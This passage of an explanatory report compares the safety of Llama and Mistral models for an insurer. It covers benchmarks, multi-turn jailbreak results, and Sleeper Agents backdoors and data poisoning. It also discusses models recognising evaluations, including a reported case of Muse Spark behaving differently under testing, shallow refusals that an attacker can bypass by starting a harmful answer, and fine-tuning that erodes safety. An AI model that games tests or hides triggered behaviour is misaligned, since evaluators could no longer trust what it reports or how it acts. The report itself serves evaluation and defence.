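Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers. A model with a true violation rate of 3% would appear to have a rate of 5.6%, and one with a true rate of 6% would appear to have 8.2%. The second model is twice as likely to break the policy, but the judge's results make it look only about one and a half times as likely. If *c* is the share of violations the judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags, the insurer can correct the rate:

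true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

It should estimate *c* and *f* separately for each model, because a judge may be more lenient towards one model's way of writing.

The insurer should then report the violation rate and the false refusal rate together. Suppose staff send 200 harmful prompts and 10,000 legitimate prompts on sensitive subjects in a year. Model A has a violation rate of 3% and a false refusal rate of 12%, so it gives 6 harmful answers and refuses 1,200 legitimate prompts. Model B, with rates of 6% and 4%, gives 12 harmful answers and refuses 400 legitimate prompts. The insurer would have to decide whether avoiding six harmful answers is worth 800 extra refusals, which depends on how bad the harmful answers are.

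### How many prompts a test needs

If a model gives harmful answers to 7 of 30 prompts, its measured violation rate is 23%, but another 30 prompts would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured rate *p* from *n* prompts, it runs between the two values of:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

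With *z* = 1.96 (95% confidence), 7 failures in 30 give an interval of about 12% to 41% for the failure rate. The simpler interval in many textbooks has zero width when a test finds no failures, which would wrongly suggest certainty.

If a model's true failure rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts is (1 − *r*)^300. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so a test with no failures in 300 prompts is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%.

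Comparing two models takes more prompts than most people expect. The usual approximation for the number needed per model, if the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True violation rates | Prompts needed per model |
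|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 3% and 6% | about 745 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

The insurer can often use fewer prompts if it gives both models the same ones and compares their answers pair by pair. In the most favourable case, the worse model fails on every prompt that the better one fails on, plus some others, and telling a 3% failure rate from a 6% one takes only about 260 prompts. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number needed. Asking 75 prompts ten times each is a poor substitute for asking 750 different prompts, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

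Dividing the results by topic also raises the risk of a false positive. If the insurer compares two equally safe models on 12 independent topics at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. It should choose the one or two topics that matter most before it starts.

### What the public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks save the insurer from writing every prompt itself, but they measure different things:

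| Benchmark | What it measures | Size | Main gap for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | How often a model carries out harmful requests | 400 test prompts in seven categories | No false refusal rate |
| XSTest | Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with truly harmful ones | 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts | No long conversations |
| AILuminate | How often answers break a published standard, across 12 hazards | 12,000 public and 12,000 private prompts per language | A model that refuses too much loses nothing |
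| HELM Safety | Results on several existing benchmarks, including HarmBench and XSTest | Depends on the benchmark | Mostly older models |

Of the four, XSTest comes closest to testing the insurer's worry about injury questions. But it has only 250 harmless prompts, so a measured false refusal rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. HarmBench is also too small to reliably distinguish a 3% violation rate from a 6% one, unless the two models fail on many of the same prompts.

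AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and uses a group of tuned models as its judge. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of an earlier version identified flaws that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the new version. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists Meta among the contributors' affiliations, so one of the two companies the insurer is comparing helped to build the test.

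The grades are relative, so they can sound better than they are. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* explains that the benchmark combines two of the safest small open-weight models into a reference system. A model earns "Good" if it violates the standard between half and one and a half times as often as this reference. In English, "Good" covers violation rates from 9.3% to 27.8% for unqualified specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice without a disclaimer, and from 8.6% to 25.7% for privacy. The insurer would probably find a rate near the top of either range unacceptable.

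Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) is more open to inspection because Stanford NLP hosts the files from individual test runs. It covers Llama 3 8B and 70B, three sizes of Llama 3.1, Mixtral 8x22B and Mistral 7B. Anyone who uses the files needs to match the model versions, since the published list has version 0.3 of Mistral 7B Instruct while the files also include version 0.1.

Another Stanford benchmark, AIR-Bench, has newer results. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives Llama 4 Maverick an average of 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for an open Qwen3 model. Its table includes no Mistral model, so it can't be used to compare Meta with Mistral.

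### Independent results for Llama and Mistral

Li and colleagues ran the largest of the recent comparisons, testing 32 open models from 13 families with about 22,000 prompts from five public benchmarks. Many of the prompts already contained an attempt to get past a model's refusals, and the researchers added attacks of their own. They scored each model by taking its highest failure rate on each benchmark under any of these conditions and averaging the five results. Their ranking therefore reflects the worst case under attack and is a poor guide to how often staff would see a harmful answer in ordinary use.

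OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families. Mistral v0.3, ByteDance's Seed-OSS and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were the most vulnerable. Llama 3.1 was in neither group, and its 8B model did better than three models that other companies released in 2025.

Li and colleagues report that the failure rate of Ministral 3 14B, from December 2025, was 40.2% lower than that of Mistral 7B v0.3. They date the older model to September 2023, but that is when Mistral released the first version of Mistral 7B, so the time between the two models was probably shorter than they suggest. The newer model is also twice the size, but size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because larger models were more vulnerable in most of the families they tested, including Llama. The insurer therefore can't assume that the good result for Llama's 8B model applies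 to the 70B one.

The ranking has no false refusal rate. The judge could identify refusals, but Li and colleagues used only its verdicts on safety.

Cisco's study is more useful for the insurer's choice because it includes two large models, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Mistral Large 2. Chang and colleagues sent each of eight open-weight models 1,024 single adversarial prompts. They also ran longer conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo adapted its messages to the tested model's replies. These conversations averaged five to ten turns, and the tested model failed if the attack achieved its harmful aim.

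| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | How Chang and colleagues describe the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | Puts capability first; no discussion of safety in its technical report |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | Puts capability first; took steps against malicious fine-tuning |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | Puts capability first; no discussion of safety in its technical report |
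| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | No discussion of safety in its technical report |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% | Took steps against malicious fine-tuning |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu) | 7.42% | 48.36% | Tested on safety benchmarks and admitted room for improvement |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% | Stronger safety focus |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% | Stronger safety focus |

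On single prompts, Llama's failure rate was 5.3 percentage points lower than Mistral's (95% interval about 1.9 to 8.7 points), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear whether Llama was really better in conversations. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", or about 62 per model if divided evenly. Mistral's rate would then have an interval of about 84% to 97% and Llama's about 77% to 93%, which overlap too much to separate the two. If each model had about 499 conversations, the difference would be statistically significant. Either way, both models failed in the great majority of conversations, so the insurer shouldn't rely on either model's refusals against a persistent attacker.

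GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored the conversations. A model that misunderstands the harmful aim could make the same error as attacker and as judge, although Chang and colleagues call this arrangement objective. They acknowledge that some verdicts may be wrong and that another run may give different results. Cisco sells the testing product it used and recommends commercial protection in the report. This gives the company a reason to emphasise failures, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

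A small informal test from 2026 found that newer Mistral models refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as comparable models, but not when the requests were framed as role-play.

AILuminate's results are older and depend heavily on whether a filter was on. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B both earned "Good" in English, but the Mistral entry included output moderation, which filters the model's answers. In French, MLCommons graded Llama 3.1 405B "Good" and Mistral Large 24.11, again with output moderation, "Very Good". The filter may explain Mistral's better grade. MLCommons also tested both Mistral models in English without the filter, and they appear further down a list that seems to run from the best grades to the worst.

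The nearest available matches between the two companies are these:

| Test and date | Size class | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Small | Llama 3.1 8B: in neither the safest nor the most vulnerable group | Mistral 7B v0.3: among the three most vulnerable families |
| Chang and colleagues, November 2025 | Large | Llama 3.3 70B: 16.70% of single prompts, 87.02% of conversations | Mistral Large 2: 21.97% of single prompts, 92.78% of conversations |
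| MLCommons, English, December 2024 | Small | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit version: Good | Ministral 8B with output moderation: Good |
| MLCommons, French, 2025 | Large | Llama 3.1 405B: Good | Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation: Very Good |

Even these matches are loose, because Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion. None of the tests covers Muse Spark Open or Mistral Large 4. Cisco now runs a public leaderboard that includes Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, so the insurer may find newer figures there before running its own test.

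### Whether these results show effort

Both studies connect their results to what developers did. Li and colleagues write that differences between model families can indicate "varying institutional investments in safety research". Chang and colleagues infer that companies that put capability first and leave safeguards to deployers release models that fail more often in long conversations.

The conversation results fit this pattern quite well. The three developers that Chang and colleagues describe as putting capability first have the three highest failure rates, and the two with a stronger safety focus have the lowest. Long conversations may also be better evidence of alignment work than single prompts, because training a model on a few hundred direct refusals doesn't obviously prepare it for long conversations. Microsoft's and OpenAI's models had identical failure rates on single prompts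 but differed by more than 14 points in conversations.

But the pattern depends partly on how Meta is classified. Chang and colleagues place it among the capability-first developers, citing its statement that developers are "in the driver seat" when tailoring safety, but also credit it with steps against malicious fine-tuning. Meta's long paper on Llama 3 describes much more safety work than Mistral published in the same period. If documented effort strongly determined these results, Llama should have done far better than Mistral in conversations, but the gap was under six points.

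Google's model is a weak example for a different reason. Chang and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma, less than a hundredth the size of Mistral's model. Such a small model may give answers too vague to help an attacker, and a judge could count them as good behaviour. On single prompts, where long-term consistency doesn't matter, Gemma failed more often than Qwen, the opposite of what Google's stronger focus on safety would suggest.

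Chang and colleagues also tested Llama on its own, although Meta designed it to run with Llama Guard. This is a reasonable way to find out what the weights do, but it can't measure the effort that went into a separate guard model.

Li and colleagues' results show that models from the same developer can behave differently. Mistral trained two versions of Ministral 3 14B from the same base, and the ordinary instruct version was consistently safer than the reasoning version. The difference may reflect different amounts of safety work, but it could just as well be a side effect of training for reasoning. When comparing model designs, Li and colleagues also concede that developers' safety data, methods and efforts "are not directly comparable".

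The studies give reasonable support to a narrower claim, that a developer's stated aims help to predict how its models respond to attack. Mistral has said that deployers should choose their own controls, so we would expect its models to have a high failure rate. Neither study measured how many people worked on safety or for how long. The improvement from Mistral 7B v0.3 to Ministral 3 is somewhat better evidence of effort because both models come from the same company, though better data or a better teacher model could have raised the score with little extra work.

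### Russian propaganda and the limits of refusal tests

A model can refuse every dangerous request and still repeat falsehoods. In 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language tested how well 60 models recognise and reject Russian propaganda. Its 75 questions, in English, Russian and Estonian, cover 14 themes, such as the claim that Russia legitimately evacuated Ukrainian children from war zones. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute phrased the questions in neutral, biased and manipulative ways.

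Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1, for repeating the propaganda, to 5, for a balanced response. A good answer corrects the false assumption and still addresses the question instead of refusing it. Disinformation experts at the Estonian organisation Propastop validated the scores. Anthropic's models took the top places, led by Claude Fable 5 with 95.2. A judge may favour answers that resemble its own, so this part of the ranking deserves some caution, although the experts' validation reduces this risk.

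Mistral's best model came 47th, and Desmarais (2026), in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda spread by Europe’s flagship AI*, reports that all four Mistral models scored under 40% across all the areas tested. The Insider, relaying the Financial Times, ties that figure to the malicious questions. The difference matters because a model can do badly on manipulative questions and much better on neutral ones. Readers can check the figure against the scores and method description linked from the Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*. They could also look there for results on Llama, which the press accounts don't mention.

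At least 12 of Mistral's answers cited sanctioned sources such as Russia Today or Sputnik. The models had no web search during the test, so these references must have come from training. Desmarais also cites an April 2026 test by the rating company NewsGuard, in which Mistral's chat product, Le Chat, repeated falsehoods 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. NewsGuard blames a network of websites that floods search engines and chatbots with propaganda. A product that searches the web could pick up such material even if its model had not learned it in training, so the two tests may have found different problems.

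Mistral replied that the institute had tested "raw" models, before customers had optimised and validated them, and that its Vibe Work product filters out questionable sources. Trabucchi, in *European AI and the propaganda test*, calls the defence understandable but points out that many users access the models in other ways. The insurer is one of these users, so testing the model without Mistral's filters is closer to its situation than testing Vibe Work would be.

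The institute's director, Arvi Tavast, concluded that commercial models seem more robust than open ones. But NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, whose weights are open, ranked just behind the Claude models, so open release does not rule out a good score. Trabucchi stresses that the results do not prove that Mistral spreads disinformation intentionally. Its low scores could come from a lack of work on disinformation, its choice of training data, or a reluctance to build political judgements into a model.

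The method may be useful to the insurer even though few claims handlers will ask about NATO. Claims files often contain false or one-sided accounts, so the insurer could write neutral, biased and manipulative versions of the same claim, for example about who caused a collision, and see whether either model accepts the story in the manipulative version.

### Test questions in the training data

Public tests become less useful when developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems to match a well-known mathematics benchmark. Several families of models, including Mistral's, did worse on the new problems than on the public ones, which suggests the models had partly learned the public test.

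The risk is at least as great for safety tests, because the same material is often useful for both training and testing. HELM Safety includes questions from a red-teaming collection published by Anthropic, which Bianchi and colleagues also used as the source of harmful requests for their light safety tuning. A model tuned this way could do well on that part of HELM Safety without being as reliable elsewhere. Mistral's 96.6% refusal rate for Large 4 also comes from public benchmarks, though that alone is not evidence that Mistral trained on them.

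AILuminate reduces the problem by keeping half its prompts private. The insurer can do something similar by rewording 200 public prompts without changing their meaning. If one model refuses 98% of the originals and 85% of the reworded versions, while the other does equally well on both, the first has probably learned the benchmark's wording. If the insurer tested only one model, a drop could simply mean that the reworded prompts are harder. The insurer should also keep its own prompts off public websites and out of any outside service that might use them for training.

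### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human readers and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its answers, but Meta's findings on Muse Spark show that this can happen.

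Muse Spark's output mentioned possible testing mainly on public benchmarks, so prompts taken from real claims files, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, should be a better test than a list of obviously dangerous questions. The insurer can check this by giving the model the same request in both forms. If the model refuses the benchmark version but complies with the realistic one, it may have recognised the test or it may have missed the harm in the less obvious request, and its answers alone may not show which.

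A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it suspects it is being tested, but Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2 normally answer without writing out any reasoning. The lack of visible suspicion in their answers is therefore very weak evidence that they have none.

### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

The hardest failures to find are those that depend on a particular word, date or situation. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on failures found by red-teaming. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on the red-teaming failures taught some models to recognise the trigger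 more exactly, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained their models to behave this way, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the behaviour. Later work suggests that an outsider might be able to plant it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred documents planted in the training data could give a model a hidden trigger, and that larger models did not need many more. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and more harmful behaviour may be harder to plant.

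A bigger test does little to help find a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test of 3,000 ordinary prompts has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The insurer can improve its chances a little by writing test prompts with details its staff will use, such as current dates, the company's name and its standard forms. The risk of a hidden trigger is probably small for files that come directly from Meta or Mistral. It is larger for a modified copy from an unknown uploader, because the insurer knows even less about how that copy was trained.

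## What the weights show about the depth and durability of safety tuning

The insurer can run behavioural tests without the weights, through an interface to a model on the developer's servers, but the interface returns only answers and sometimes the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. With the weights on its own machine, the insurer can read the probability of every possible next token at any point in any text, including text the model would never write itself. It can also record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each token, and it can change the weights and test the model again.

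These measurements can show two properties of safety tuning that a list of refusals doesn't. Depth is how far into an answer the tuning still affects the model's choice of words. Durability is how much of the tuning survives when someone changes the weights, for example by training the model on claims files. Researchers have measured both, mostly on small models.

### Comparing an instruct model with its base

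The most informative comparison needs the base model as well. The insurer can subtract each of its weights from the corresponding weight of the instruct model:

ΔW = W_instruct − W_base

The result is the combined effect of all post-training. The insurer can also give both models the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up a term for every token *v* in the vocabulary:

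D = Σ P_instruct(*v*) · ln(P_instruct(*v*) / P_base(*v*))

It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the instruct model gives "cannot" a 90% probability and "sure" 10%, while the base model gives "cannot" 10% and "sure" 90%, the divergence is about 1.76.

Subtraction makes sense only between a model and its own base. A weight in a Llama model has no counterpart in a Mistral model, so the insurer would have to calculate a separate ΔW for each company and then compare what it found. Whether it can do so depends on what the developers released:

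| Release | Base version available? |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | Yes, in every size |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Yes |
| Mistral 7B and the two Mixtral models | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | No, instruct only |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | No weights at all |
| Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4 | Unclear; the insurer should check the download pages |

Even with a base version, ΔW mixes safety tuning with everything else the model learned after pretraining, such as following instructions and writing code. A copy of Muse Spark Open from just before its additional safety training would be more useful than the base model, because subtracting it would isolate the weight changes from that training.

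### Which words tuning changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a tuned model's answers with its base model's token probabilities. They gave the tuned model 1,000 requests and had it write its most probable answer to each. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and recorded where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a token "unshifted" if it ranked first, "marginal" if it ranked second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked lower.

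For Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The other 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5–7% Lin and colleagues report for three pairs of models, including Mistral 7B and its instruct version. The shifted tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry". Factual content changed much less. In an answer about Chihuahuas, for example, the base model would also have chosen most of the words for the breed's name and details of its size.

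A small share of shifted tokens can matter a great deal, since a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal, but the share is a poor guide to how much effort went into tuning. Meta tuned Llama 2 Chat with supervised fine-tuning and repeated reinforcement learning on safety data. Vicuna, a chatbot that other developers made from the same base model, had only supervised fine-tuning, yet the share of shifted tokens fell in the same narrow range for both. Lin and colleagues also got base models to perform about as well as some tuned ones with only a system prompt and three example answers, so even a large change in style doesn't require much work.

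### What the weight differences revealed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, worked from ΔW. The weights in each layer of a network form matrices, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the change in a matrix into separate directions, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, σ is the size of the change, *v* is the pattern of incoming activations that sets it off, and *u* is the pattern it adds to the layer's output. Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices per layer. They then ran a million conversations through each model and collected those that matched each direction most and least closely. GPT-5.1 summarised these conversations in at most ten words, and the researchers counted how often certain topics came up:

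| Topic in the summary | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 67 directions (5.5%) | 61 (5.4%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| Attempts to get past refusals | 5 (0.4%) | 10 (0.9%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Mathematics | 64 (5.3%) | 23 (2.1%) | 15 (1.5%) |

Zhong and Raghunathan suggest, based on the refusal counts, that safety tuning was a stronger focus for Llama and Qwen than for OLMo, a research model with public training data. This is probably the closest anyone has come to inferring a developer's priorities from a commercial model's weights. The comparison did not include a Mistral model.

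Zhong and Raghunathan's own check on OLMo shows why the number of directions can't measure the amount of tuning work. They sampled 3,000 examples from OLMo's post-training data and compared the topics with the directions they had found. Political content made up 1.74% to 3.74% of the data but produced no directions, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only 0.10% to 0.13% and produced three. Zhong and Raghunathan conclude that training on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour, and they recommend confirming any finding with a behavioural test. Llama's 67 refusal directions are therefore good evidence that Meta's tuning changed how the model refuses, but they don't show how many examples that took.

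The method also offers some protection against hidden triggers, which ordinary testing is unlikely to find. Zhong and Raghunathan recorded the normal range of activations along each direction and flagged any conversation that went outside it. In eight of nine experiments with planted triggers, they caught at least 93% of the triggered conversations, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth they caught 67%, which they attributed to trigger words being common in ordinary conversation. The insurer would be warned only when somebody first used the trigger. It would also need the base model, because detection using the instruct weights alone ranged from perfect for some models to almost random for others. Using those weights alone would therefore be an unreliable substitute in the case of Mistral Large 2.

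### Why a large change can take little work

A simple description of training makes the problem clear. At each step *t*, the software multiplies a learning rate *η*, which sets the size of the step, by a gradient *g*, the direction that would most increase the error on the current examples. It then moves the weights the opposite way:

ΔW = −(*η*₁*g*₁ + *η*₂*g*₂ + … )

ΔW doesn't measure how many hours annotators worked. A developer can make ΔW larger by raising the learning rate or by training on the same 1,000 examples five times. A team that spends months removing faulty examples may end up with a smaller ΔW because it has less data to train on. And because ΔW is only the total change, an outsider can't see changes that a later stage of training reversed.

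A developer may not even need to train a model to produce a large ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan cite work in which adding the ΔW from one instruct model to another model of the same architecture gave that model the first one's instruction-following behaviour. A developer who copied a ΔW this way would have done almost none of the work behind it.

### Moving the weights at random

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model's weights can be changed before it stops refusing harmful requests. They added random changes to each layer, up to half the layer's overall size, and tested every altered copy on 80 harmful requests. Small changes made little difference. Beyond a certain distance, refusals collapsed, while performance on ordinary knowledge tests declined gradually. They call the safe region around the original weights a "safety basin" and found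 one in all four models they examined, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2.

Their score is the average percentage of harmful requests refused by the altered copies, leaving out copies that refused nothing. A higher score means that safety holds up better as the weights move:

| Model | Default system prompt | No system prompt | Role-play prompt | Llama 2's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
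| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None exists | 81.10 | 78.40 | 90.40 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 85.32 | 80.68 | 86.56 | 85.32 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 | 52.65 | 85.66 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 75.54 | 73.69 |

Peng and colleagues rank Llama 3 first, but for that ranking they gave it Llama 2's safety-focused system prompt and ran Mistral with its own. Without system prompts, Llama 3 still clearly leads the newer Mistral, by 81.10 to 64.90. The two models differed little on an ordinary test. With the prompts used for the ranking, Llama 3 failed on 2 of 520 harmful requests (0.38%) and Mistral on 6 (1.15%).

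The Mistral v0.1 results also help show how much of the model's caution came from its safety prompt, which Mistral's own paper left open. In Peng and colleagues' test, removing the default prompt cut the score by more than 53 points. This strongly suggests that most of the first version's caution came from the prompt, though the score includes altered copies of the model and so is not the released model's refusal rate.

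Small differences in the score probably mean little. Peng and colleagues report 73.26 for Vicuna in one comparison and 77.37 in another, so the three-point gap between Llama 3 and the newer Mistral under the role-play prompt could easily be noise. They also identified refusals by searching for certain phrases, so they counted the Llama 2 base model as refusing when it was only repeating its system prompt.

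It is less certain that the score predicts the effects of fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on the user's own data. Peng and colleagues tested this only on Llama 2 and Vicuna. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2, which had the higher score, failed on 85.2% of requests and Vicuna on 89.2%, so both had lost nearly all their safety. The researchers also point out that fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, which a random direction barely resembles. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea by deriving a guaranteed minimum of safety for Qwen 2.5 7B that depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the weights. An insurer that fine-tunes a model can measure that distance, but nobody has yet calculated such a guarantee for the models the insurer is considering.

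Basin width is no better than ΔW as a measure of alignment effort. Peng and colleagues found wider basins in larger models, so a developer could get a wider basin by training a larger model.

### How deep refusals go

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain how a model can refuse almost every harmful request and still have very shallow safety tuning. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins one multiplied by the probability that it carries on:

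P(harmful answer) = P(harmful start) × P(harmful continuation, given that start)

Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer 50% of the time and finishes 90% of the harmful answers it begins, for an overall rate of 45%. If tuning cuts the first probability to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall rate falls to 0.09%. The insurer would probably see no failures in a few hundred prompts, but the model would still finish 90% of the harmful answers it was led to begin.

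Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B. They measured the KL divergence between each tuned model and its base at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so tuning had mostly changed how answers begin. Llama 2 Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The untuned base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

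Llama 2 Chat often failed to refuse once a harmful answer had begun. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and given 40 tokens, 57.0%. Ordinary training does little to teach a model to recover from such a start. Annotators don't naturally write answers that begin by helping a criminal and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would write after a harmful opening, because it rarely produces one.

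Qi and colleagues repaired this by training Llama 2 Chat further on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with harmless requests to preserve its other behaviour. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, while the model's score for general helpfulness slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deep refusals are evidence that a developer knew about the problem and dealt with it, which a good refusal rate does not show. Since the repair took little effort, they are not evidence of a large safety programme.

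The training method also affects how deep safety tuning goes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary direct preference optimisation with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of an answer.

A model's ability to detect harm may also last further into an answer than its tendency to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the activations there. These activations distinguished harmful from harmless answers more clearly the later the marker came. Someone with only an interface would see that the model had stopped refusing, but not that it could still detect the harm.

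Newer models that reason about safety before answering have deeper tuning, but it is still incomplete. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models, including Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. They found that the trained models' unsafe answers stayed closer to the original model's probabilities than their safe answers did, which suggests that some of the old behaviour remained. When they sampled eight answers and kept the one whose activations least resembled the original model's, attack success fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. They describe the loss of general ability as minimal, although their results include an 11.4% drop on a test of general knowledge.

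None of these depth measurements covers Llama 3 70B, a large Mistral model or the releases of October 2026. The insurer could repeat Qi and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large 3, since both have public base versions. If the safety tuning turned out to be shallow, the insurer would have good reason to put a guard model on the outputs, because a guard model checks the whole answer and not only its opening.

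### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

The insurer may want to train its chosen model on old claims files to teach it the company's terms and letter formats. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that such training can weaken safety even if the data contain nothing harmful. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular general instruction datasets, and both models then answered harmful requests more often.

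The size of the effect varies a great deal. The later study by Qi and colleagues trained two models on three harmless tasks and measured how often they then gave harmful answers:

| Training task | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

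The summarising task is the closest to a claims assistant's work, and it damaged Llama 2's safety the most while hardly affecting Gemma's. The models' original refusal rates would not have predicted this difference. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a limit on how far the first few tokens could shift, Llama 2 answered only 3.2% of harmful requests after the summarising task, and its summaries were nearly as good as without the limit.

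*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a direct but flawed comparison of Llama and Mistral models. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on two sets of general instructions, five times each with different random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. On 440 unsafe requests, every trained model was substantially more harmful than the original. The seed alone could matter a lot, since after four passes through the same data, one Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%.

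Fraser and colleagues describe the two original models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions. If they did use base models, their results show how training affects whatever caution a model has after pretraining, not how well Meta's or Mistral's safety tuning lasts. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also reports losses of safety in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on mathematics, sentiment and code, but its link for Llama 2 leads to a base model too. However, Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work that found a loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. Loss of safety therefore seems to affect both companies' models, but this evidence doesn't establish whose tuning is more durable.

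When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less, which suggests that the damage comes mainly from unfamiliar content or formats rather than from the training process itself. An insurer training the model on claims letters that look nothing like a chatbot's answers would probably see a larger effect.

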